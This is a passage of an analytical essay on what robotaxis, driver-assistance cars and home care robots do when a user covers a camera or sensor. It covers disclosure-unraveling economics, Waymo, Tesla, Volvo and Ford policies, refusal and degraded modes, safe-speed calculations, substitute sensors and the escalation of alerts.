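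Now suppose the company starts banning riders who cover the camera. Innocent riders mostly stop, and their rate falls from 1% to 0.05%, or about 50 rides. If wrongdoers carry on as before, their 30 coverings now make up 37.5% of all coverings. That share has risen only because innocent riders gave up their privacy on about 950 rides, and the number of wrongful rides is still 100. The company could still cite the 37.5% as proof that covering is suspicious and that the ban was right.

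| Assumption | Coverings by wrongdoers | Coverings by others | Share involving wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30 | 999 | 2.9% |
| Penalty deters only innocent riders | 30 | 50 | 37.5% |
| Penalty deters both groups equally | 1.5 | 50 | 2.9% |

The share depends heavily on who responds to the penalty. In the last row, wrongdoers also cut their covering to a twentieth of what it was, and the share stays where it started. Somebody planning an assault might risk a ban to avoid being filmed, or might leave the camera clear to avoid attracting attention. A company can't tell which from the coverings alone. It would have to use other evidence, such as complaints from victims, to find out how many rides involved wrongdoing and whether that number had changed.

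The starting rate of wrongdoing matters just as much. If 1 ride in 100,000 involved a serious wrong, rather than 100 in 100,000, the first row would show 0.03%. Minor offences such as smoking are presumably much more common, so a covered lens might be a better clue to them, though the stakes would also be lower.

### When silence counts as guilt

Economists call this kind of feedback *unraveling*. Milgrom (1981) showed in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers in his model expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to the product. Grossman (1981) developed the same line of argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

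In *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), the legal scholar Scott Peppet applies the unraveling argument to personal data and explains it with a crate of oranges. A buyer knows that the crate holds at most 100 oranges but can't open it before paying. The seller may stay silent but faces stiff penalties for lying. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because the buyer would assume a silent seller has fewer. Buyers then take silence to mean 99 at most, so a seller with 99 speaks up too. The same reasoning continues down to the seller with one orange, so buyers conclude that a silent seller's crate is empty.

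Leaving the camera clear in a robotaxi corresponds to speaking up. Riders who behave perfectly and don't mind being filmed have no reason to cover it. Once they leave it clear, the riders who still cover it look a little worse on average, which gives the next-best-behaved riders a reason to stop covering it too. Suspicion alone can be enough to cause this, even without a ban.

Peppet saw the beginnings of this in car insurance. One American insurer offered drivers up to 25% off for accepting an electronic monitor in the car, and he asked how long it would be before refusing one amounted to admitting bad driving. He also quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners in León, Mexico. The executive expected everyone to join because opting out "puts more of a flag on you". Neither case involves a covered lens, but a driver who tapes over a camera that an insurer relies on would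 be in much the same position as one who refuses the monitor.

### Where the argument fails

Unraveling requires low disclosure costs. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives an exact condition for a financial version of the problem, in which managers decide whether to reveal information about their firms. Let *x* be the value of a manager's information, with the worst possible news worth zero, and let *c* be the cost of revealing it. Complete unraveling is a possible outcome if and only if *x* − *c* is never below zero, meaning that no manager would rather have others assume the worst than pay to disclose. Even then, there may be other stable outcomes in which some managers stay silent.

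Cabin and home cameras probably fail to meet this condition all the time. The woman with the towel may rather have her daughter wonder what she is doing than have anyone see her undressed. She has a strong reason not to be seen, and it is unrelated to wrongdoing. As long as enough people like her keep covering their cameras, a covered camera remains weak evidence of guilt.

The other side must also know that the silent person has something to disclose. Peppet notes that a seller who has never counted the oranges can't easily prove that he hasn't, so the buyer can't tell ignorance from concealment. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists this doubt, along with disclosure costs, among the standard reasons why unraveling is incomplete. Dirt and glare create a similar doubt about cameras. If many lenses go dark by accident, an operator has less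 reason to treat any one dark lens as a refusal to be seen.

A switched shutter spares the software from guessing whether a lens is dirty, but it also creates a record that somebody probably closed it on purpose. An operator inclined to suspicion can then more easily work out whom to suspect.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people draw the expected conclusion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin found that players in a simple game disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and that many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. In *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, Benndorf, Kübler and Normann had participants play workers who could pay to reveal how productive they were. Unraveling was frequent, but less so than the theory predicts.

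People judge silence too harshly. *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (John, Barasz and Norton, 2016) reports seven experiments in which observers trusted people less when they chose to withhold personal information. In one test, 89% of participants preferred a job candidate who admitted to getting an F at school over one who declined to answer, PBS reports, even though the second candidate's grade could not have been worse. Participants thought both had probably failed but considered the silent one less trustworthy. The experiments didn't test reactions to covered cameras, but if people react to those in the same way, an operator's staff may suspect a rider more than the numbers justify.

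The reaction appeared when hiding was voluntary, so closing a robot's shutter automatically may prevent it. If the shutter closes whenever the robot enters a bathroom, nobody there has chosen to hide, and the closed shutter gives no reason to suspect them.

Social norms can have a similar effect. Peppet borrows the judge Richard Posner's example that attractive people would gain by going about undressed, yet nobody concludes that people who wear clothes are ugly. He also cites a study of about 3,000 applicants to American colleges that made test scores optional. Women and African American applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonable scores, possibly because they regarded the test as unfair. People who regard cabin cameras as unfair might likewise cover them even if they have nothing to hide. But Peppet doubts that norms will protect information that is worth money, and a driver's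 habits are valuable information to an insurer.

Peppet also considers laws against asking for information, disclosing it or using it. Laws against asking rarely work, because people with favorable information volunteer it anyway. Laws against disclosing would be hard to apply to cameras, because they would forbid riders to leave the lens clear. A law against use seems to fit better. It would let a robotaxi company respond to the loss of its camera, for example by asking the rider to uncover the lens, but forbid the company to treat the covering as evidence of wrongdoing. The 999 innocent riders in the example would then have less reason to stop covering the camera.

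## When should the system refuse to run?

A system can refuse to run because it has lost information it needs for the task, without assuming that anyone meant harm. The loss is the same whether a vandal, a worried bystander or a wet leaf covered the lens.

The case for refusal is strongest when someone covers a robotaxi's outside sensors. A car that can see only a short way ahead can drive slowly enough to stop within that distance, but slowing down doesn't help in a direction where it sees nothing. If tape covers the only sensors that look left, the car can't safely pull out of a side street at any speed, because it can't detect a cyclist coming from the left. The cyclist never agreed to this risk and has no way of noticing it.

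Partial driving automation relies on an attentive driver. Once tape covers the cabin camera, the system may have only a steering wheel sensor left, which can detect a hand but not closed eyes. It can't distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who has fallen asleep, though most drivers who cover the lens may well be watching. Refusing to steer causes an attentive driver little inconvenience, since they can drive the car themselves.

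These arguments justify refusing only the functions that need the blinded sensor. They don't justify stopping a robotaxi when a scarf covers its cabin camera, because the car doesn't use that camera to drive. To refuse the ride, the company would need another reason, such as being unable to see whether a passenger has collapsed.

### Waymo's rule on tampering

California requires any company that charges for driverless rides to file a Passenger Safety Plan. Under the plan Waymo filed in January 2026, a car that detects manipulation of its external sensors stops safely, or stays stopped, until it is safe to proceed, and alerts support staff. Depending on what happened, the staff may end the trip, and the rider may face action on their account or be reported to the police.

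Waymo had used the same wording in its March 2025 plan. State officials approved the newer plan in August 2026, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

The rule combines a safety measure with a penalty, and the two need different evidence. Stopping makes sense whoever touched the sensor, but penalising the rider is fair only if the rider did it. A rider may not know that a passer-by has put a sticker on a camera. Staff can take such circumstances into account under the rule and avoid punishing a passenger for what a stranger did. The rule doesn't specify how the car or the staff establish that it is safe to proceed.

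Waymo's rider rules are shorter. They ban touching the outside sensors, put the driving controls off limits, and warn that the company monitors the important controls. Neither these rules nor the plan's sections on riders, support and emergencies contain a rule about covering the cabin cameras.

The terms of service use broader language. The October 2023 version forbids riders to tamper with any equipment "installed in or on the car", and its examples include cameras (Waymo, 2023). Hanging a scarf over the ceiling camera might count as tampering, although the terms don't mention covering. If it did count, the company could suspend the rider's account, but the automatic stop in the safety plan would still apply only to external sensors.

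Avride, another robotaxi operator, also leaves the question open. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) prohibit interfering with "any aspect of the Vehicle's equipment" and list consequences ranging from a warning to permanent loss of the account. This range suits covered cameras better than a single penalty, because the company can treat a coat left over a camera by mistake differently from a smashed lidar.

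### Before the journey and in the middle of it

Refusing to start is usually the least dangerous way to refuse, because the car is already parked and the person inside can get out or remove the tape from its sensors. But they can't make the trip while the car refuses, which may matter a great deal if they are trying to leave a remote car park at night or get away from someone who threatens them.

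Withholding one feature disrupts the user less than refusing to run. A Level 2 car with a covered cabin camera can keep its automated steering off and still let the driver drive. IIHS, the insurers' research body, asks for this in its safety ratings.

Stopping partway through a trip is the most dangerous way to refuse, because the stop can cause a crash. Waymo tells riders that its cars will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road when that is the safest course, and that riders should stay inside with their seat belts fastened and contact support. A car stopped in a live motorway lane is safe only if every approaching driver notices it in time.

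Covered sensors also make rescue harder. When a trip is interrupted, Waymo staff check the car's camera feeds or other signals to find out why, so tape on the outside cameras could block their view as well as the car's. Staff can move a car from a freeway lane onto the shoulder by remote control, but only in very limited circumstances, at very low speed and over a very short distance.

The passenger may not feel safe in the meantime. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists a case in which two people reported feeling trapped in a Waymo while something obstructed its sensors.

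A stopped car can also endanger or delay people who have nothing to do with it. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the city's buses and trolleys, objected to Waymo's expansion partly because the cars might shut down and block streets or trolley tracks. It cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park during the outage to avoid adding to congestion or obstructing emergency services, according to Future Transport News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage*. Officials at the California Public Utilities Commission replied that safe driving on public roads is a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and did not decide whether the fear about trolley tracks was justified.

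Taping over one car's camera won't stop a whole fleet, but that car can hold up a trolley if it stops on the tracks. Waymo says it designs its cars to avoid stopping on rail tracks and gives them detailed maps of crossings. A car with a covered camera can still use the map if it can work out where it is.

A simple comparison shows when a moving car should stop at once and when it should first go somewhere better. Let *a* be the extra risk of a serious crash for each minute the car drives with the sensor covered. Let *t* be the number of minutes to a safer stopping place, and *s* the extra risk of stopping here instead of there. The car should carry on to the safer place if

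*a* × *t* < *s*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping in a motorway lane adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of a serious crash. If driving with a covered cabin camera adds a risk of 1 in a million per minute, the car could drive for up to 100 minutes before that risk exceeded the risk of stopping, so it should head for the next exit. If driving with covered outside cameras adds 1 in 1,000 per minute, the limit is six seconds. The car should stop almost immediately, even in its lane, unless the shoulder is right beside it and it can still tell that the shoulder is clear.

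A Level 2 car also needs somebody to take over when it stops steering. If the driver tapes over the lens and dozes off, and the system responds by switching off the steering, nobody is steering a car that travels about 90 metres every three seconds at 110 km/h. It would be safer for the system to warn the driver, keep steering until the driver has clearly taken over, and slow to a stop if that doesn't happen. It can still refuse to switch on at the start of the next journey.

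The same reasoning applies to a care robot, though the hazards differ from those on a motorway. If a sleeve falls across the robot's camera while it is helping someone out of a chair, it should lower the person back into the chair, if its other sensors allow that, and only then refuse to try again. It should not let go or lock its arm halfway. A robot that has only been asked to fetch a blanket can refuse straight away, since this leaves the person no worse off than before they asked.

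### Ignition interlocks and impaired-driver detection

Some cars already won't start until the driver passes a breath test. They have an *ignition interlock*, a breathalyser connected to the starter that lets the car start only if the driver's sample shows little or no alcohol. Courts and licensing authorities commonly order people convicted of drink-driving to install one.

The interlock treats starting and stopping differently. During the journey, it prompts the driver for more samples at irregular intervals. If the driver fails or ignores a test, the interlock records a violation and may set off the horn or lights, but it leaves the engine running because cutting the power in traffic could cause the kind of crash it is meant to prevent.

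In a 2011 review of 15 studies, Elder and colleagues found that rearrests for drink-driving were typically about two-thirds lower among offenders with an ignition interlock in their car. The benefit disappeared after the device was removed, which suggests that the car's refusal to start prevented the offences and that drivers had not changed their habits.

With an alcohol interlock, a missing reading counts as a failed one. A driver who blocks the mouthpiece or doesn't blow can't start the car. This strictness is easier to defend than in an ordinary car because the driver has a drunk-driving conviction, knows what the device requires and has been asked directly for a sample.

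The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 requires the US road safety agency, NHTSA, to mandate a different kind of system in new passenger cars, one that detects impaired drivers and then prevents or limits their driving. The system must work passively, so drivers would not have to blow into anything. It might measure alcohol in the cabin air or through the skin, or track the driver's eyes and steering.

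NHTSA missed its November 2024 deadline to issue the standard. In January 2024 it had published an early notice that asked the public questions but proposed no specific requirements. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted down an attempt to cut off money for the work, so the mandate survived, but NHTSA had still not issued the standard.

Neither the law nor the 2024 notice specifies what a car must do if the driver covers the sensor. Read literally, the law requires the car to act when it detects impairment, and a covered camera can't detect it. A carmaker could therefore argue that the car may drive off as usual, which would let a drunk driver defeat the system by taping over the camera.

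Copying the interlock and treating a blocked sensor as a failed test would close that gap, but it would also stop drivers whose sensors were blocked by accident. Suppose, again with invented figures, that drivers start their cars 500 million times a day, and that dirt, glare or a badly placed parcel blocks the sensor once in every 10,000 starts. The rule would then prevent 50,000 starts a day, mostly by sober people. Many could wipe the lens and leave a minute later, but those with a broken camera would be stuck until a garage repaired it.

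A compromise would be to ask the driver to clear the lens, allow a limited number of journeys before a faulty system must be repaired, and tighten the limits if the same car is repeatedly found with a covered sensor. Some drunk drivers would still be able to drive during those first few journeys. How much that matters depends on how many would think of covering the sensor, which nobody can measure before the cars are on the road.

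### Is it fair to make the service depend on being watched?

Refusal can turn a safety rule into a condition of service, so that users must accept being watched or go without the system. Waymo's August 2026 privacy policy offers robotaxi riders choices such as limiting location data and deleting their account, but not switching off the cabin camera. California residents also have rights to see, correct and delete their data and to opt out of its sale, and the policy recognises their right not to suffer discrimination for using them, but none of these rights lets them ride without being filmed.

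Avride has riders "expressly consent" to video recording, and to consent on behalf of any children they bring. That consent carries less weight when the rider has no other way to travel, and the same is true of agreeing to Tesla's ban on blocking the Cybercab's camera.

Companies can reply that users still have other services when one is refused. This is a good answer for a privately owned Level 2 car. If the car won't steer with its cabin camera covered, the owner can still drive it to the same place at the same time and loses only some convenience. The objection is also weak when somebody covers a robotaxi's outside sensors, because the car needs those sensors to drive, and refusing to run doesn't make the passenger accept being filmed.

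The reply is weaker when the alternatives also have cameras. The security expert Bruce Schneier told NPR that an Uber has a camera recording the back seat most of the time. If he is right, a passenger who gives up a robotaxi to avoid being filmed may well be filmed by the next driver. When a trip is cut short, Waymo may send another of its own cars to finish it, but that car also has cameras.

It also fails for people who can't drive. Three organisations for blind people were among the 29 groups and individuals who wrote to the California Public Utilities Commission in support of Waymo's expansion, and supporters often mentioned access for people with disabilities. Some blind passengers may want the cameras, since Waymo's support staff can look through them to help a rider find the way. Others may want to ride without the cameras, but they can't drive themselves instead.

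If the law required every new car to monitor its driver for impairment, even people who can drive would lose much of their choice. Someone who objected couldn't avoid monitoring by buying a different new model. They could keep an old car for a while, or hope that the standard allowed a sensor that measures alcohol without taking pictures.

Sometimes the company could also use a less intrusive sensor for the same purpose. InsideEVs describes how five friends squeezed into a Waymo, which takes four passengers, and learned that it would not continue until one of them got out. A support agent told them that the car's cameras had helped show they were over the limit. The limit is reasonable, and a scarf over the cabin camera might have hidden the fifth passenger. But seat sensors could probably count people too, so needing to count them wouldn't justify refusing every ride with a covered camera.

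The woman with the towel may have the fewest alternatives. If she can't stand up without the robot's arm, and the arm won't move while the camera is covered, she has to choose between being watched while she undresses and staying in her chair. If the robot does need to see her to lift her safely, its maker could give it pressure and distance sensors good enough for lifting, so that she can leave the towel over the camera.

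## When can it keep working, in full or in part?

A robot vacuum that navigates by laser may not need its camera to clean a floor. *Sensor location and function*, a page from a Bosch manual, shows a robot vacuum with a camera cover that the owner can slide shut. The vacuum navigates with a laser system, a contact sensor and crash sensors, so it can probably clean with the cover closed. Bosch doesn't say so outright, and an owner would want to know this before closing the cover.

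If the task doesn't need the camera, the vacuum should carry on as normal. Stopping would protect nobody, and owners would soon learn to leave the cover open.

Other functions of the same machine may need the camera. Suppose the vacuum also lets its owner check on the dog from work, and uses the camera to recognise loose cables. With the cover closed, the owner loses the view of the dog, as they would expect. The vacuum can still clean, but its brushes may catch a cable, so it should warn the owner before it starts.

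A car doesn't always need its cabin camera either. According to *Designed for Trust* (2026), an article by Ford's safety and design teams, the driver-facing camera is active only while the driver uses certain steering features. Taping over the lens makes no difference on a drive without those features.

Some participants in the study *It’s like a pet... but my pet doesn’t collect data about me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) wanted a privacy mode in which a home robot records and processes no data but keeps performing its other functions. The 36 participants, aged 3 to 67 and from 15 American households, imagined living with a robot and designed privacy features for it. They worked in a laboratory furnished as a living room, with a wheeled robot that a researcher controlled. Almost all the households wanted physical controls, such as a lens cover or an off button.

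A moving robot can't stop processing data entirely, because it has to detect the furniture. The maker would have to decide which data the privacy mode blocks and explain that to the household. A mode that turns off the camera and microphone but leaves the bumpers working would probably satisfy most people.

Li and colleagues also recommend that robots use low-fidelity sensors, such as motion sensors, for routine work, and turn on a camera only after an explicit wake word. They recommend a physical cover too, and a clear light or sound whenever sensors are on. A robot built this way would lose little when somebody covered its camera, because it would rarely use the camera anyway. However, the participants were designing for an imagined future, and the researchers found that people wouldn't necessarily use the features they wanted. One man thought that repeatedly telling a robot not to collect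 data would be "a little too much". A cover avoids this problem because it stays closed until somebody opens it.

### What carmakers do when the cabin camera is blocked

Tesla uses the steering wheel to check for the driver's hands when the cabin camera can't see them. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, from the 2026 Dutch manual for the Model 3, describes a feature that steers, turns at junctions and changes lanes while the driver supervises. A green indicator shows that the camera is monitoring the driver and that hands-free operation is enabled. If the camera can't clearly see the driver's hands and arms, the car periodically displays an instruction to apply slight force to the steering wheel.

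Tape over the lens would presumably trigger that message. But Tesla also warns that the whole feature may switch off if "a camera becomes obscured". It doesn't specify whether this includes the cabin camera, so a driver can't tell from the manual which response to expect.

A driver who keeps ignoring the prompts gets stronger warnings and then loses the feature for the rest of the drive. If the driver still doesn't steer, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Tesla calls each loss of the feature a strikeout, and five strikeouts suspend it for a week, although cruise control remains available. Drivers who cover the lens but respond to every prompt would not get strikeouts. Tesla's 2025 US manual for the Model S, also titled *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes the same steering-wheel check, but a strikeout there expires after seven days instead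 of three and a half.

Tesla introduced this arrangement in 2024. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that a software update made the cabin camera the main check on attention, with exceptions for cars without one, poor visibility, and drivers in sunglasses and low-brimmed hats. According to Not Tesla App's *Tesla FSD V12.4.1 Goes Out*, drivers who had fitted a camera cover for privacy couldn't use the camera-based check. Sunglasses no longer prevent monitoring, so fewer conditions now trigger the fallback.

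A simpler lane-keeping feature checks the driver mainly through the steering wheel. Tesla's *Autosteer* requires the driver's hands on the wheel at all times and detects them by the slight resistance they create as the wheel turns. The car may also use the cabin camera, if it has one, to check where the hands are. Covering the camera therefore removes only a secondary check.

Volvo gives less detail about what happens when a camera is covered. In the manual for the electric EX90, Volvo Cars' *Driver behavior detection* describes two cameras that track the driver's posture, eyes and signs of fatigue without recording. It tells drivers not to cover the cameras and says a message will appear on the instrument panel if they are covered. The EX60 version adds that a blocked system "can trigger a response" from other features, including emergency stopping, collision warnings and Pilot Assist, which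 helps with speed and steering. It doesn't specify which response follows a covered camera.

Volvo Cars' *Pilot Assist conditions and limitations* describes using Pilot Assist with or without steering assistance. Volvo could therefore respond to a covered camera by turning off steering assistance and keeping speed control, though the company doesn't state that it does. Drivers must already keep their hands on the wheel, so checking that they do would not be a new safeguard.

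The usefulness of that check depends on the sensor. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, found that the hand sensing in another Volvo, the EX30, was not robust. It also found that the car doesn't lock the driver out of the assistance system after repeated warnings. These findings may not apply to the EX60 or EX90.

Ford takes the strictest approach of the three. Its BlueCruise feature lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while they watch the road. If something blocks the camera, Ford says the car gives increasingly strong audible and visual warnings, then returns control to the driver. Ford doesn't mention checking the driver's hands as an alternative.

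Some drivers can't use hands-free driving even though they haven't covered the camera. A Ford support page lists bright sunlight, very dark glasses and eye misalignment among the reasons the camera may keep BlueCruise from turning on. A driver can take off the glasses but may not be able to correct the misalignment. A hands-on mode would let more of these drivers use some of the car's assistance.

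Tesla's fallback has the opposite weakness, because the car keeps steering in city traffic with a steering-wheel check that can't detect a driver reading a message. Tesla also doesn't describe any reduction in top speed when the camera can't see the driver's hands.

Turning off the automatic steering and keeping only the cruise control seems a better compromise. Steering requires drivers to look at the road fairly often, unlike just nudging the wheel. Tesla already leaves cruise control on for suspended drivers, so its cars can work this way.

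A car could also become more cautious when it loses the camera. The EX60's collision warnings may come earlier than usual if the driver isn't fully focused. With the camera covered, the car can't detect whether the driver is focused, so it could give the earlier warnings to everyone. Attentive drivers would hear some warnings they didn't need, but that is a minor drawback if inattentive drivers stay protected.

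### Why a silent change of mode is dangerous

A degraded mode is safe only if the user knows about it. Ford's hands-free mode allows the driver to let go of the wheel, but its adaptive cruise control manages only speed and following distance, so the driver must steer. The two feel much the same on a straight road. If a covered camera made the car switch from the first to the second without warning, the driver might not notice until the road curved.

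They would then have very little time. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 110 km/h in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, which leaves 0.85 metres on each side. The road begins to curve with a radius of 1,000 metres, and nobody steers. After going straight for *s* metres, the car is about *s*²/(2 × 1,000) metres from the middle of the lane, so it reaches the line after about 41 metres, or 1.3 seconds. The driver would have to realise what had happened, grasp the wheel and turn it in that time.

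Ford tries to prevent this confusion by turning the instrument display blue in hands-free mode and adding a text notice. Tesla uses a chime and an on-screen alert when Full Self-Driving disengages. The chime matters because a driver looking out of the window won't notice an icon changing colour.

Even a deliberate action can leave the driver unsure which mode the car is in. Turning the wheel cancels Tesla's Autosteer, but whether cruise control stays on depends on a setting the driver may have chosen months earlier. Someone who borrows the car could expect it to slow down when it is still holding its speed.

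A silent loss of monitoring is harder to notice because the car's movement doesn't change. Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning* describes a feature that uses the cabin camera to warn people who look away from the road while driving manually. The feature may give no warning when something obstructs the lens. Tesla displays an alert when the feature is unavailable. This alert is essential because a driver could otherwise take the lack of warnings as a sign that they were paying enough attention.

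The care robot could mislead its owner in the same way. If it stops checking for falls whenever a towel covers its lens, she has to know, or she may take a risk on the wet bathroom floor because she expects the robot to call for help. The robot should tell her when monitoring stops and keep a visible sign on until it resumes, since a light going out is easy to overlook.

She also needs to know when monitoring starts again. If the towel slips off and the robot returns to normal operation without alerting her, it may film her while she thinks the lens is covered. A sound at that moment would give her a chance to put the towel back.

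### How fast a robot can safely move with a shorter range

When a robot's sensors have a shorter range than usual, its stopping distance determines how much it has to slow down.

Let *d* be the distance at which the robot reliably detects an obstacle ahead, *t* its reaction time and *a* the rate at which it brakes. At speed *v*, it travels *v* × *t* before the brakes take effect. Braking then takes *v*/*a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). At the highest safe speed, the two distances together use up the whole range:

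*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = *d*.

Multiplying by 2*a* and rearranging gives a quadratic equation, *v*² + 2*atv* − 2*ad* = 0. Its positive solution is

*v* = *a*(−*t* + √(*t*² + 2*d*/*a*)).

Suppose a home robot brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts in 0.2 seconds. Its camera detects obstacles 3 metres away, so it can travel at up to 2.26 m/s, faster than most people walk, and still stop in time. If a user covers the camera with a towel, the robot has only short-range sensors that reach 0.3 metres, and its safe speed falls to 0.6 m/s. It keeps about a quarter of its speed with a tenth of the range because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

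The result is sensitive to the assumptions. A robot carrying a hot drink may have to brake more gently. If a person is walking towards the robot at speed *u*, they cover a distance of *u*(*t* + *v*/*a*) before it stops, which must be added to the left side of the first equation. The table shows the effect on the safe speed with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds.

| Situation | Range of 3 m | Range of 0.3 m |
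|---|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle, braking at 1 m/s² | 2.26 m/s | 0.60 m/s |
| Stationary obstacle, braking at 0.5 m/s² | 1.63 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| Person approaching at 1 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² | 1.45 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

If the robot can sense only 0.3 metres ahead, a speed that is safe around furniture is far too fast around a toddler who runs at it. At 0.08 m/s, the robot would need more than half a minute to cross 3 metres, so it might as well wait until the person has passed. A maker who tested the degraded mode only in an empty room would miss this problem.

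The formula also works for cars. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² and reacts in half a second can travel at 72 km/h if it detects obstacles 50 metres ahead, but only at 18 km/h if it detects them 5 metres ahead. The lower speed may suit a car park, but on a motorway it could cause a crash from behind. The formula does not account for that risk because it covers only obstacles ahead.

### Can other sensors take over?

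The system could get the missing information from another sensor instead of slowing down or dropping a function. Radar, for example, can detect a person without taking a picture, by sending out radio waves and measuring their reflections.

Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, reports that the company's newest cars use a radar above the rear-view mirror, instead of the seat sensors, to detect whether anyone is in the cabin. The article gives no figures for the radar's accuracy. Detecting a person in the seat also doesn't show whether they are watching the road, so the radar can't replace the camera as a check on attention.

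A substitute sensor gives users one more sensor to cover. Tesla warns that blocking the cabin radar will disengage both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, according to the same report. When the car has a poor view of the driver's hands, it accepts a nudge of the wheel instead, so Tesla is apparently stricter about losing the radar.

Another option is to use low-resolution pictures. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences*, asked 62 people about the images a home robot might collect. Two-thirds would not let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces. Most found pictures of a face or an identity card acceptable at 32 by 32 pixels or fewer, but preferred 16 by 16 or fewer. They also preferred a robot that captures low-resolution pictures to one that takes sharp pictures and blurs them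 afterwards.

In a second survey, 149 people judged still pictures from ten trips by a real robot past faces, passports, credit cards and private chats. When the robot was more than 3 metres away, people most often judged 32 by 32 pixels coarse enough to show nothing private. At about a metre, the most common choice fell to 16 by 16, and at 30 to 45 centimetres many people wanted only 8 by 8. Huang and colleagues therefore propose that robots reduce the resolution as they approach, and that the owner choose how early this happens.

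The researchers acknowledge that coarse pictures make it harder for a robot to recognise its surroundings. The surveys measured what people found acceptable, but not how often the robot bumped into things. The participants averaged about 27 years old, and none of the pictures in the second survey tested how people feel about being undressed in front of a robot. So the results offer little guidance on what an older woman would accept in her bathroom.

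A third approach uses a cover that lets some light through. In *Privacy-Preserving Pose Estimation for Human-Robot Interaction*, Xia, Tang and colleagues (2020) covered a lens with one to three layers of a plastic freezer bag, so the camera recorded people as blurred shadows. A neural network sharpened the shadows, and a standard program then worked out the person's pose by locating points on the body, such as the joints.

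The researchers placed an uncovered camera beside the covered one for comparison, and recorded two actors reading, exercising and drinking at distances of 2 and 4 metres. With two layers of film, the system detected 95.9% as many body points as it did in the clear pictures, and 90.1% of the detected points were within 10 pixels of the right place. With three layers, the figures were 95.4% and 88.7%. Multiplying the two rates shows that the system put about 86% of the points in roughly the right place with two layers, and about 85% with three.

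The sharpening step was necessary. When existing methods for hazy or dark pictures replaced it, fewer than 7% of the detected points were in the right place.

The evidence that the film protects privacy is weaker. Xia and colleagues used a standard measure of image quality to show how much the film degraded the pictures, but they didn't test whether anyone could recognise the actors. They also trained their network to make degraded pictures resemble clear ones. A network that restores the outline of an arm might restore other details too, so a maker would need to test what a determined viewer could recover. The actors also never fell, so the system hasn't been shown to detect a fall.

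Film and coarse pictures can't help once a thick towel is over the lens, so the maker has to offer them beforehand as alternatives to the towel. Radar could keep working after the camera is covered, and its radio waves can pass through cloth. This makes radar more useful for detecting a fall, but also easier to use without the person realising.

### When a substitute defeats the purpose of the cover

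The woman with the towel doesn't want to be seen undressing. Switching on a second camera would get around her decision. The robot can respect the decision and still offer some protection by using a radar that detects only whether somebody is lying on the floor, provided she agreed to this when she set up the robot.

The steering-wheel check is an acceptable substitute because the driver has to take part in it, knows each time it happens, and reveals only that a hand is on the wheel. Volvo's two cameras are a harder case because a driver who tapes over one may think nobody is watching while the other still tracks their face. There is good reason to monitor a driver who is using steering assistance, but the car should make clear that the second camera is on.

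Who receives the information also matters. Hubers, Andrulis and colleagues (2015), in *Video Manipulation Techniques for the Protection of Privacy in Remote Presence Systems*, studied robots that send video to a remote viewer. Their software hid objects from the viewer, while the robot kept the original pictures. In a test with 140 people, blacking out valuables or painting the background over them hid them much better than blurring. Such a filter could stop a daughter from seeing her mother undress, but it would not satisfy a mother worried about hackers or the robot's maker, because the clear picture would still exist.

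The system can't tell from a covered lens which of these worries led someone to cover it, so it should use only the substitutes that the person has already accepted and those that collect no new information about the person, such as the bumpers. The best time to ask about substitutes is during setup, when the woman is dressed and in no hurry. The robot should describe each substitute by what it reveals, such as "I can tell if you are on the floor, but I can't see you", because the word "radar" means little to most people.

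In a shared home, one person's agreement doesn't cover everyone. Many participants in the study by Li and colleagues wanted a separate profile for each member of the household, and most suggested that the robot recognise people by their faces, voices or other physical features. A robot with a towel over its camera can't recognise faces, and it shouldn't start listening for voices just to find out whose settings apply. It should follow the strictest settings in the household until somebody identifies themselves.

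## Whom should it alert, if anyone?

A care robot that can no longer check for falls, or a robotaxi company that can no longer see its passenger, may have to tell somebody. There are usually several people it could alert, and most of them would learn something that the person who covered the sensor wanted to keep private. From least to most intrusive, the options are the user, a contact the user chose, the operator's staff, an employer or relative the user didn't choose, the emergency services and the police. A system should move down this list only when nobody earlier on it can deal with the problem.

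### What each message should contain

An alert should state a fact, such as "The camera is unavailable", and give the time, the function that has stopped working and any answer from the user. It should leave motives out, because most people who cover a camera have probably done nothing wrong, and someone who receives a report of "suspicious behaviour" can't tell how weak the guess is.

| Recipient | Example of a suitable message |
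|---|---|
| User | "The camera is covered, so I can't check for falls. Shall I leave it that way?" |
| Contact the user chose | "Fall checks stopped at 19:40. Your mother hasn't answered two questions. She asked me to tell you if this happened." |
| Operator's staff | "Cabin camera unavailable since 22:14. Car driving normally. Rider hasn't answered the on-screen message." |
| Employer | "Driver-facing camera unavailable from 12:05 to 12:35. Truck parked throughout." |
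| Relative the user didn't choose | "Fall checks are off at the moment." |
| Emergency services | "Radar shows someone lying on the bathroom floor. The resident is 81 and hasn't answered two questions. A neighbour has a key." |
| Police | "A passenger says that another passenger is threatening her. We can't see inside the car." |

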